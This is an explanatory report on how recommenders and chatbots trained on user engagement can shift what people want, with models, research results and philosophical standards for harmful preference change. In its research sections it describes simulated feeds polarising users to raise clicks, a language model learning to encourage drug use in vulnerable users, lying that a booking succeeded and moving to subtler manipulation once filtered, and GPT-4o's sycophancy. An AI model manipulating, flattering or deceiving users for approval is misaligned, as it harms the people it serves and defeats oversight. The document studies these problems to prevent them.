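Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31% of the participants' use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on their model and on a sample that was not representative of American adults, though weighting the sample to resemble the population made the estimate larger. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. Demand for such tools seems lower outside the experiment, since only 5% of the sample had been using one. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with consistent planning. They do not count against the idea of a habit stock, which applies equally well to people who don't plan.

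### How small pushes add up

A habit stock leads to a simple equation for cumulative influence:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + e

Here S(t) is how far a system has shifted someone's preference by day t, beyond the baseline shift. The variable e is the push from one day's exposure, and d is the share of the accumulated shift that fades each day. Persistence, the share that remains at the next exposure, is therefore 1 − d. In Becker and Murphy's model, people choose the consumption that adds to the stock, whereas here the system supplies the push.

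Starting from zero, the shift is e after one day and e + (1 − d)e after two. Continuing in this way and adding up the terms gives:

S(t) = (e/d) × (1 − (1 − d)^t)

As the days pass, (1 − d)^t shrinks towards zero and the shift, S, approaches e/d. At that level, the amount that fades each day, d × S, equals the new push, e.

Suppose the daily push shifts a taste by 0.001 standard deviations, measured across people. If the taste follows a bell curve, a shift of one full standard deviation moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 84th percentile, so a thousandth of that is much too small to notice. The table shows how much the daily pushes add up to at four rates of fading.

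| Share that fades each day | Shift by day 90 | Level where the shift settles | Days to reach half that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.1 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.086 | 1 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.090 | 10 | 6,931 |

The daily push is the same in every row, but the final shift in the last row is a thousand times the one in the first. An assessor who knows only the per-decision stakes therefore can't tell a trivial influence from a large one. A three-month trial might not help much either, because the shifts in the last two rows are almost identical at day 90, although one will settle at 1 and the other at 10.

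The rate of fading also determines how reversible a shift is. Once the person stops using the system, a shift that fades by 10% a day is half gone within a week, while one that fades by 0.1% a day takes almost two years to shrink by half.

### Where the equation fails

A shift of ten standard deviations is unrealistic, since hardly anyone differs from the average by even four. The equation produces it because every push has the same effect, however far the person has already moved. In reality, the effect probably levels off. If each push gets weaker as the shift approaches a ceiling of 0.5 standard deviations, then with 0.1% fading a day the shift settles at 0.33 instead of 1.

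The equation also assumes that every push goes in the same direction. If a feed randomly nudges someone towards betting on some days and away from it on others, most of the pushes cancel out. If their effects fade at the same rate as before, the total shift would usually be no more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation in either direction.

People can also resist. In Becker and Murphy's model, people can spend money or effort to reduce their stock, and Becker and Murphy expect them to spend more as the stock grows. For example, a viewer who notices that half of his feed is about betting might clear his history. But resistance can wear off. In Allcott and colleagues' model, the effect of time limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but in the experiment it shrank slightly. One explanation they suggest is that people became less motivated to use the limits.

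Other processes make the equation underestimate the shift. A recommender that notices someone watching more betting videos may show more of them, which makes the push grow with the shift. If the push grows by 0.0005 for every standard deviation of shift, while 0.1% of the shift fades each day, the feedback offsets half of the fading and the shift settles at 2 standard deviations instead of 1. If the push grows by 0.001 or more per standard deviation, the shift keeps growing unless saturation or resistance stops it.

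This kind of instability is central to Becker and Murphy's theory. A strongly addictive good can have a threshold above which consumption rises to a high level and below which it falls to nothing. Two people with almost the same exposure could therefore end up consuming very different amounts. The threshold would explain why most people either smoke regularly or hardly at all. It also means that a temporary event can have permanent effects. Their example is soldiers who became addicted to drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most stopped after they came home, but many did not.

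Even without a threshold, people differ a lot. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the phone experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An average can hide such differences. Suppose a daily push of 0.001 standard deviations fades by 10% a day in nine people out of ten and by 0.1% a day in the tenth. The average shift settles at about 0.11 standard deviations, but nine people shift by only 0.01 and the tenth shifts by a full standard deviation.

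### How long acquired habits and tastes last

Much depends on how quickly real habits and tastes fade, and the phone experiment gives an estimate over weeks. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the people who had received them used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes less.

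The fall from 19 to 12 minutes is a loss of about 2% a day. At that rate, the total effect of a daily push of 0.001 standard deviations would level off at 0.05 standard deviations, and it would get halfway there in about five weeks. The underlying habit seems to fade faster. Allcott and colleagues estimate that only 30% of it carries over from one three-week period to the next, a loss of 5% to 6% a day. The effect on use lasts longer because people with a weaker habit use their phones less, which keeps the habit weak.

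This estimate rests on two periods after the payments ended, and the researchers had to assume that the stock fades at a constant rate. If a small part of the effect lasted for years, they would have missed it. They also can't tell how much of the lasting effect came from people wanting social media less, and how much came from losing touch with online friends or getting out of the routine of checking.

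Tastes in groceries last far longer. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) studied Americans who had moved from one state to another. Brand popularity varies between states, and migrants face the same shops, prices and advertisements as their new neighbours. If they still buy different brands, the likely reason is their past. The researchers matched the life histories of 38,000 households to their purchases in 238 product categories and compared the two leading brands in each.

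When people moved to a new state, their brand purchases immediately shifted about 60% of the way from the old state's pattern to the new one's. Suppose a brand has 80% of purchases in the state someone leaves and 50% in the state where they arrive. The brand's share of the migrant's purchases would immediately drop to about 62%, and the remaining 12 points would reflect preferences from the earlier home. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that such preferences explain 40% of the differences in market share between places. In an earlier version of *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, they reported that experiences from 50 years before still significantly affected what people bought.

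This is close to the test Bowles proposed, because the preference shows up outside the environment that formed it. It also shows how slowly a preference can fade. If 0.1% of a shift faded every day and nothing renewed it, only about a hundred-millionth would be left after 50 years. But migrants who keep buying their old brand may renew the preference each time, so its survival does not prove that one that was never renewed would last as long. A taste created by a feed could persist the same way, through the person's own later choices, even after they deleted the app.

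Political preferences can also outlive the system that formed them. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans after reunification in 1990. The division of Germany had exposed otherwise similar people to communism or capitalism for more than forty years. Using surveys from 1997 and 2002, they found that East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention, even after accounting for their economic interests. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. We would expect this pattern if experience accumulates as a stock, although Stigler and Becker would add that older people have less reason to learn the ways of a new system.

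The two groups were converging, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear. Part of that convergence comes from younger people replacing older ones, so an individual's views may change more slowly than the average. Communism reached people through schools, jobs and the law, all at once and for decades. The German results therefore help estimate how slowly a deep preference fades, but not how strongly a video feed influences what people want.

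## Why a system trained on user behaviour can gain by changing its users

Small influences add up to a large change in someone's tastes only if most of them push in the same direction. This can happen on a video platform without anyone there choosing the direction. A feed that learns from clicks or watch time can increase them by getting better at predicting what people like or by making people easier to please, and we can't tell from those measures alone which of the two happened.

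### A shift that pays from the third step

Many recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. The designers decide which outcomes, such as a click, earn a reward, and they set the planning horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Ana's feed earns an average reward of 0.6 per step by showing her whale documentaries, which suit her present taste. The first skateboard clip earns only 0.2, but it changes her taste, so every later clip earns 0.9. The table shows the total rewards. In its last column, each clip counts as 0.2, the value Ana would have given it before her taste changed.

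| Steps that count | Documentaries | Clips | Clips, by Ana's original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.0 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the feed does best by showing only documentaries. From three steps on, it does better by showing clips that change Ana's taste, even though by her original taste three clips are worth only a third as much as three documentaries. Training can produce this result without the software having any concept of taste. If the feed tries enough sequences on enough people like Ana, the sequences that begin with a few clips will end with higher total reward, and training will make them more common. An engineer who lengthens the horizon from two steps to three, perhaps to reduce clickbait, switches the feed from documentaries to clips without changing the reward.

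Real tastes rarely change after one clip. Suppose clips give a reward of 0.2 per step for the first k steps and 0.9 after that, while documentaries always give 0.6. Over n steps, clips give more total reward when 0.2k + 0.9(n − k) > 0.6n, or n > 7k/3. If the shift takes 30 steps, the system gains only if its horizon is longer than 70 steps. A system therefore gains from slow changes only if it counts rewards far into the future.

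The example assumes that the new taste is more profitable than the old one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests why this might be true. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. In 2024, Micah Carroll and other colleagues took up the separate question of whether Ana's earlier or later taste should set the score.

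### When short-sighted training is not enough

The simple remedy of a one-step horizon can fail, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, for instance by changing the people who use it. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not discover that behaviour however long it trained. With a one-step horizon, the incentive for Ana's feed to change her is present but hidden.

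Krueger and colleagues used a game to test whether such incentives stay hidden. In the game, an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward, while cooperating adds 1 to the next one. An agent that counts only the current reward should defect, and ordinary learning algorithms almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still counted only its current reward, because selection favoured agents that had earned more by cooperating on earlier moves.

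The same thing happened in a simulated news feed, where readers grew more interested in whatever they saw and came back more often if they liked it. Selection made the recommenders more accurate, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. A recommender can therefore improve its score by losing people whose behaviour is hard to predict, without changing anyone's taste.

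As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple games but not in the news feed.

### Feedback loops that need no planning

In Ana's example, the feed has to give up some reward at first, but a feedback loop can change tastes without doing so. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies a user whose interest in an item can rise after each click and fall each time the user sees the item and ignores it. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, if the system never stops showing an item, the user's interest in it will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it began.

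They then simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time. One had exact information about the user's current interests and always showed the user's five favourite items. It was not built to change interests, yet it shifted them faster than two recommenders that had to learn from clicks and sometimes tried other items. Only the recommender built to pick the most self-reinforcing items shifted interests faster. Random selection shifted them most slowly, but still caused some drift.

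Better prediction therefore made the loop stronger. Showing more random items usually weakens the loop, but Jiang and colleagues found that it can also speed the loop up by revealing sooner which items are most self-reinforcing. They suggest continually adding new items so that the system never has to show any one item indefinitely.

In this model, interest never fades by itself, unlike the shift in the habit equation, so it can grow without limit. The model is therefore better evidence that accurate recommendations can strengthen existing tastes than that they push people to extremes.

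### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define a narrower problem. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something other than what it would have learned to recommend if its recommendations could not affect users' preferences. A feed that only shows people their current favourites does not tamper by this definition, even if it changes their tastes a great deal, because it would do the same for someone whose tastes never changed.

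To see whether tampering would emerge, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. They assumed, based loosely on field research into polarisation, that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan.

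The algorithm learned a three-phase strategy. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which hardened their views. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse to right-wing users and left centrists alone, because it could gain nothing by polarising them.

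A much simpler policy earned about as much. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the algorithm kept settling on tampering when a safer policy was nearly as good. The result also suggests that, at least in this setting, a rule against tampering would have left the platform only slightly worse off.

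### Removing the incentive but not the effect

One way to stop tampering is to change which rewards count in training. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) marks part of the world, such as a person's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then ignores any reward the system gains through the delicate part, by calculating what each action would have earned if that part had developed as it would under some default behaviour.

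In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

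For Ana's feed, this method would value every clip at 0.2, however long the horizon. Three clips would be worth 0.6, compared with 1.8 for the documentaries, so the feed would not gain by changing her tastes. If a friend got her interested in skateboarding, the feed could still adapt to her new taste.

Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of the method in the simulated news feed from Krueger and colleagues. All three slowed the drift in readers' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers always became more interested in what they saw. The method is therefore safe only if preferences are fairly robust to influence that isn't aimed at changing them, which is hard to establish.

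### Predicting shifts and penalising them

Carroll and colleagues deal with the effect itself. Their method estimates how a new recommender would change people before a company releases it:

1. Collect records of what an existing recommender offered people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer people's preferences from these records and predict their next choices.
3. Run the new recommender on the model and track how the simulated preferences change.
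4. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers trust not to be harmful.
5. Retrain the recommender with a penalty for straying from them.

Carroll and colleagues use two versions of a safe shift. In the first, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, they change as they would if the recommender chose items at random, which the researchers treat as a stand-in for natural change. To measure how far a recommender strays from a safe shift, they ask how much the items people chose would have appealed to someone with the safe preferences. A feed that had converted Ana to skateboard clips would score badly, since the earlier Ana would have enjoyed few of them.

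Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who became more predictable when their preferences shifted in certain directions, so recommenders could gain by shifting those preferences. The table shows the total value of the items these users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
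| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, with items that the same users would have valued negatively at the start. The penalty largely fixed this and reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is about 30%, and few companies would accept it voluntarily.

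These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train on a model learned from its records, which worked almost as well in the experiment. However, the learned model overestimated the long-horizon recommender's value as judged by users' initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, so it was more reliable for comparing two recommenders than for predicting how far either would shift people.

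Using the method on real people would be harder. Records show people's choices but not their preferences, so the designers must assume how preferences lead to choices. A random feed also influences people, so it is only a rough guide to the baseline shift. And the penalty applies to any change outside the safe set, including one a person would welcome, such as Clara's discovery of opera.

Lack of data is less of an obstacle, at least for large platforms. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model, built from the records of 2.5 million users, that predicts likes, shares, dislikes and comments, but not the preferences behind them. A company could use such a model to look for harmful shifts, or to train a recommender that exploits them.

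### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chatbot makers can also train on their users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They further trained a small language model, which already had ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. The model learned to encourage drug use when the user wanted encouragement, and to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

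In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of the users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training, so an assessor looking at averages would have missed the problem.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and neither was reliable. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip.

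OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder case with real users. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o using, among other things, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Users in a small trial had seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, and said that the new reward had probably contributed by weakening the one that had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is good evidence that training on real users' approval can reward bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

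In a more controlled test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly to attract the heart reactions that users can add to a reply. In a live trial, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none, but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Strong training for hearts could make a model end its replies with repeated affectionate goodbyes, since people often leave a heart when a conversation closes.

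A heart reaction rewards a single reply, but Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with longer-term use. People whose share of heart reactions on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This doesn't show that hearts lead people to return, since people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return. Still, by choosing a signal that correlates with long-term use, a company can aim for it while training on one reply at a time.

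Choosing between versions can lengthen the horizon further. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for social chatbots. Training improved one reply at a time, with the conversation up to that point held fixed. The company then compared new versions with old ones in week-long trials, measuring how many people used the chatbot and how much they used it. Most of the versions it released increased engagement, one by 18% among active users.

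This cycle resembles the population-based training in which short-sighted agents learned to invest, because a version could win by making people keener on chatting within a few days. But with the rewards from Ana's example, a shift that lowers engagement for three days doesn't make up the loss until the seventh, so week-long trials would favour only faster changes.

Some researchers now train assistants on whole conversations. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a small assistant learned to maximise a simulated user's average rating across all turns. Training can then reward an early reply for making the user easier to please later. Williams and colleagues had earlier tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but they attributed this to unstable training and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

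Users' feedback also changes the chatbot, which can make chatbots differ more if different groups of people choose different ones. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback that was 90% Democratic for one model and 90% Republican for the other. Afterward, the models in each pair gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new, politically divisive questions. In a smaller test, pooling everyone's feedback cut the disagreement from 32% to 4%.

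The 90–10 split was deliberately extreme. If something like it occurred, users would increasingly get output from a model that people like them had trained.

### Simulated users and short horizons

The main objection to this research is that nearly all its users are simulated. In the recommender studies, tastes moved because the researchers had programmed them to. Krueger and colleagues say so explicitly, and Carroll and colleagues admit that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The simulations are convincing evidence that ordinary learning algorithms can find and exploit a shift in users' tastes that increases their reward, but not that such shifts are common or large among real people.

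*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that language models simulating users tend to slip back into behaving like helpful assistants, and that the internal signal associated with the user's role weakens as a conversation goes on. Such simulations may therefore be least realistic in long conversations, which matter most for slow influence.

Real people can also notice what a feed is doing and use it less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that users who cut back in this way can limit or prevent unwanted changes in their opinions while still getting some benefit from the platform. However, many participants in the phone experiment seemed to find it hard to cut back.

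The feedback loop itself also occurs outside simulations. In a large randomised experiment on a real platform, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a temporary campaign had lasting effects on engagement, apparently because the recommender learned from how people behaved during it.

Critics can also point out that many deployed systems have short horizons, which is a good reason to doubt that feeds are carrying out elaborate plans to change their users over months. Short horizons are less reassuring about loops like the one Jiang and colleagues describe, in which showing people their current favourites gets the best immediate results and also strengthens those tastes.

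Some platforms do train for the longer term. Carroll and colleagues had already cited work by YouTube and Meta that improved real recommenders through reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning does not always optimise for long-term results. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns directly from users' reactions, which raised watch time by 0.6% in a live trial. A reward for watching the next video is still short-term, even when the system is trained this way.

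*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest designed to increase long-term engagement and bring people back, and now uses in several parts of its service. One rewards recommendations that lead people to use Pinterest for something beyond their established interests. For example, someone who came for recipes might start planning a garden, and might be glad of it. In live trials the rewards improved engagement and retention, but we can't tell from those measures whether people found more of what they already wanted or came to want something new.

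## When a change in what someone wants is a harm

Anyone who wants to classify AI systems by their effects on preferences needs a standard for telling bad changes from good ones. Even if Pinterest could prove that its recommendations had given a cook a new taste for gardening, we still wouldn't know whether it had harmed her. Teachers and friends change people's preferences too, and most of us are grateful to them.

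Normally we could ask whether the person is better off by their own lights. But someone whose preferences have changed may give two answers, rejecting the change beforehand and endorsing it afterwards. Three invented cases show why it is hard to choose between these answers:

- Jonas thinks jazz is noise. His music app slips a few jazzy songs into his playlists, then more, and after a year he loves jazz and goes to concerts.
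- Viktor's video feed moves in small steps from pranks to humiliations to real beatings. He used to look away when someone got hurt, and now he enjoys it.
- Mira talks to a companion app every evening. She used to see friends twice a week and no longer wants to. She says she is content, and she means it.

All three now approve of how they have changed. Most people would probably say that the app helped Jonas and the feed harmed Viktor, but would disagree about Mira. A good standard should explain the first two judgements and help us decide about Mira.

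### From variable tastes to changing selves

Economists mostly avoided this problem until Harsanyi (1953) examined it in depth in *Welfare economics of variable tastes*. Harsanyi judged people's welfare by what they say they prefer, not by outside principles. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this approach requires comparing a person's satisfaction before and after the change on a single scale. Jonas might have given a pop concert 7 out of 10 last year and might give a jazz concert 9 today. Because his tastes have changed, it isn't obvious that the 9 means more satisfaction than the 7, just as it isn't obvious when two different people give the scores.

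The social theorist Jon Elster criticised later economists who relied on the same comparison. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he also gave a reason to distrust contentment. The title comes from the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's "adaptive", meaning that people unintentionally stop wanting what they can't have. Mira's contentment may be adaptive. If her friends stopped inviting her after she cancelled a few times, she may have lost interest in their company because she could no longer have it. Adaptation isn't always bad, though. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming is better off than one who keeps longing to run.

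In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul examined how people choose whether to undergo such changes. Paul argued that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't rely only on her present preferences, because they may not last, or on her future ones, because she doesn't yet know what it will be like to have them. Paul concluded that people can't make such choices rationally in the ordinary way.

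Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, disagreed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposed taking a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves want. In a simplified example, the earlier Jonas rates a year of pop at 7 and a year of jazz at 2, while the later Jonas rates them at 5 and 9. With equal weights, pop scores 6 and jazz 5.5. Giving the later Jonas 60% of the weight raises jazz to 6.2 and lowers pop to 5.8.

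The result therefore depends on the weights, and it is unclear where they should come from. Carroll and colleagues add that people who reconsider the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. An AI system could also influence the weights, for example by persuading Jonas that his future self knows best.

### Seven standards, three cases

The table applies seven possible standards to the three cases. It assumes that Jonas likes discovering music, that Viktor never wanted to be cruel, and that Mira would once have hated to lose her friends but had never thought about how her wishes might change.

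| A shift is a harm if… | Jonas | Viktor | Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| the earlier self would reject the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the later self rejects it | No | No | No |
| either self rejects it | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| it departs from the baseline shift | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| it conflicts with the person's meta-preferences | No | Yes | Unclear |
| it came about through manipulation | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
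| it makes the person's life objectively worse | No | Yes | Probably |

#### The earlier self, the later self, or both

The system can't meet the standard by changing the earlier self's preferences, because they formed before it could influence them. But relying on those preferences also favors views based on ignorance. Jonas rejected jazz before he could hear what the musicians were doing, and a bigot might not want to become tolerant. Defenders can reply that people should overcome their ignorance by choice, not because a company decided it for them. That is a reasonable answer for adults, but a girl who has used a feed since she was eight has no adult preferences that formed before the feed could influence her.

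The later Jonas knows both kinds of music, which is a good reason to trust him instead. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein took a similar approach to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. They considered a nudge acceptable if it made people better off as judged by themselves. However, *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses an objection from Paul and Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. If later approval is the standard, a feed that converted Viktor completely would do better than one that left him with doubts. A possible remedy is to ask people only after they have spent time away from the system. This would help if Viktor's approval depended on constant exposure, but not if his new taste had become permanent.

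According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew suggests that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. Viktor's feed fails this test because the earlier Viktor would have been appalled. Pettigrew distinguishes people's tastes at one moment from their overall judgement, which also gives some weight to their tastes at other times. The earlier Jonas can therefore dislike jazz and still think it would be fine to become a fan. Without this distinction, his earlier dislike would rule out ever coming to like jazz. The distinction allows many harmless changes, but it doesn't help when people can't imagine the result well enough to judge it, which Paul thinks is often the case.

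#### The baseline shift

A regulator could avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later selves by asking what would have happened without the system. But this standard, like the penalty for straying from "safe shifts", counts against welcome discoveries, such as Clara's love of opera or Jonas's love of jazz. Ashton and Franklin (2022) find it unsatisfactory for that reason in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*.

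The baseline might also be bad. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how we should judge a recommender if people would have become more polarised without it. They also point out that "without it" could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Choosing one of these involves a value judgement, even if it looks technical.

Supporters can reply that a baseline at least doesn't require officials to decide which tastes are good. This makes it useful for finding out how much a system changed someone, but not whether the change was bad.

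#### Meta-preferences

Ashton and Franklin would look instead at people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so that he wouldn't miss out on the food. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would benefit him, even though he dislikes them now.

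People also have preferences about how they change. Someone might be happy to pick up a taste for mushrooms through cooking lessons but not through hidden advertising. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender should predict how an item will change a user and ask permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. The comparison makes the proposal look a little easier than it is, because predicting how thousands of items will change one viewer is harder than describing a film.

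Judging by meta-preferences gives the expected verdicts on Jonas and Viktor. Viktor's wish to be a decent person counts against the feed, even while he enjoys the beatings. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change meta-preferences too. If the feed continues until Viktor is proud of no longer being squeamish, his cruelty will fit his meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a new burger bar may change what people want for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Nobody knows how stable meta-preferences would be under a system that gained by changing them.

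Some meta-preferences are also weak or missing. In their 2022 call for research on preference change, Franklin and colleagues accept that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Mira had no view on whether she should keep wanting her friends' company, because it never occurred to her that she might stop.

#### How the change came about

Perhaps what matters is what the system did to people, and not what they ended up wanting. If Jonas's app had lied to him about what it was playing, many people would object even though he now loves jazz. The law against manipulation partly takes this approach, though it is concerned with behaviour. Carroll and colleagues found four features in earlier accounts of manipulation, and each causes problems:

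- **Incentives.** In training, the system gains by changing the person. But a system may never act on such an incentive, and it may manipulate people without one, for example by imitating manipulative text.
- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning to change the person. Requiring intent excludes accidents, but researchers don't agree on how to detect it in software.
- **Covertness.** The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them. It is unclear how much they must know, since even engineers don't fully understand these systems.
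- **Harm.** The change leaves the person worse off. If this is part of the definition, we can't use manipulation to decide which changes are harmful, because we need to know that first.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. When people know about an influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. Ashton and Franklin disagree, arguing that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. This seems true of a gambler who understands why near misses on a slot machine keep him playing.

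The harder problem is that an innocent process can have a terrible result. Viktor's feed may have shown him whatever he was most likely to watch next, without any deception. One reply is that he never got to judge the change as a whole. He would have refused to go straight from pranks to beatings, but the feed offered him only small steps, and he couldn't see where they led. This is a good argument, but it would also count against a piano teacher whose pupil never imagined practising for four hours a day. Philosophers have not worked out the difference between these cases in much detail. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that work on autonomy has hardly addressed preference change.

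#### An objective account of welfare

The remaining option is to ask whether the person's life is going better, whatever their earlier or later self thinks. On such accounts, health, knowledge and friendship are good for people even if they don't want them. By that standard, Jonas has gained something, Viktor has lost something, and Mira has probably lost something too, although solitude suits some people.

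The main objection is that this lets officials overrule people about their own lives. Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by asking what people would want if they were calm and fully informed. Franklin and colleagues reply that preferring calm reflection to strong emotion is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel most themselves when their emotions are strong. *What I Really, Really Want*, a Justice Everywhere blog post on nudging, lists three further objections to the idea of "true preferences": that they don't exist, that governments couldn't know them, and that they may not matter morally.

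Defenders of objective welfare don't have to settle every case. People disagree about whether a hermit lives well, but few think that learning to enjoy beatings is good for anyone. An objective standard may therefore be good enough for extreme cases and for young children, whose parents and teachers already have to judge what is good for them.

### Eight objectives for a system that can change its user

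These disagreements also matter to engineers, who have to decide which preferences an AI system should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues (2024) start from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step.

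Carroll and colleagues let the reward function, which is normally fixed, depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which can include preferences, beliefs and moods. They write R_θ(s, a, s′) for the score that a person in state θ gives to action a when it leads from situation s to situation s′. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation, so the same step can get different scores from the same person at different times.

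In one example, a system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. If it stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. The table shows how Bob scores each action in each state.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

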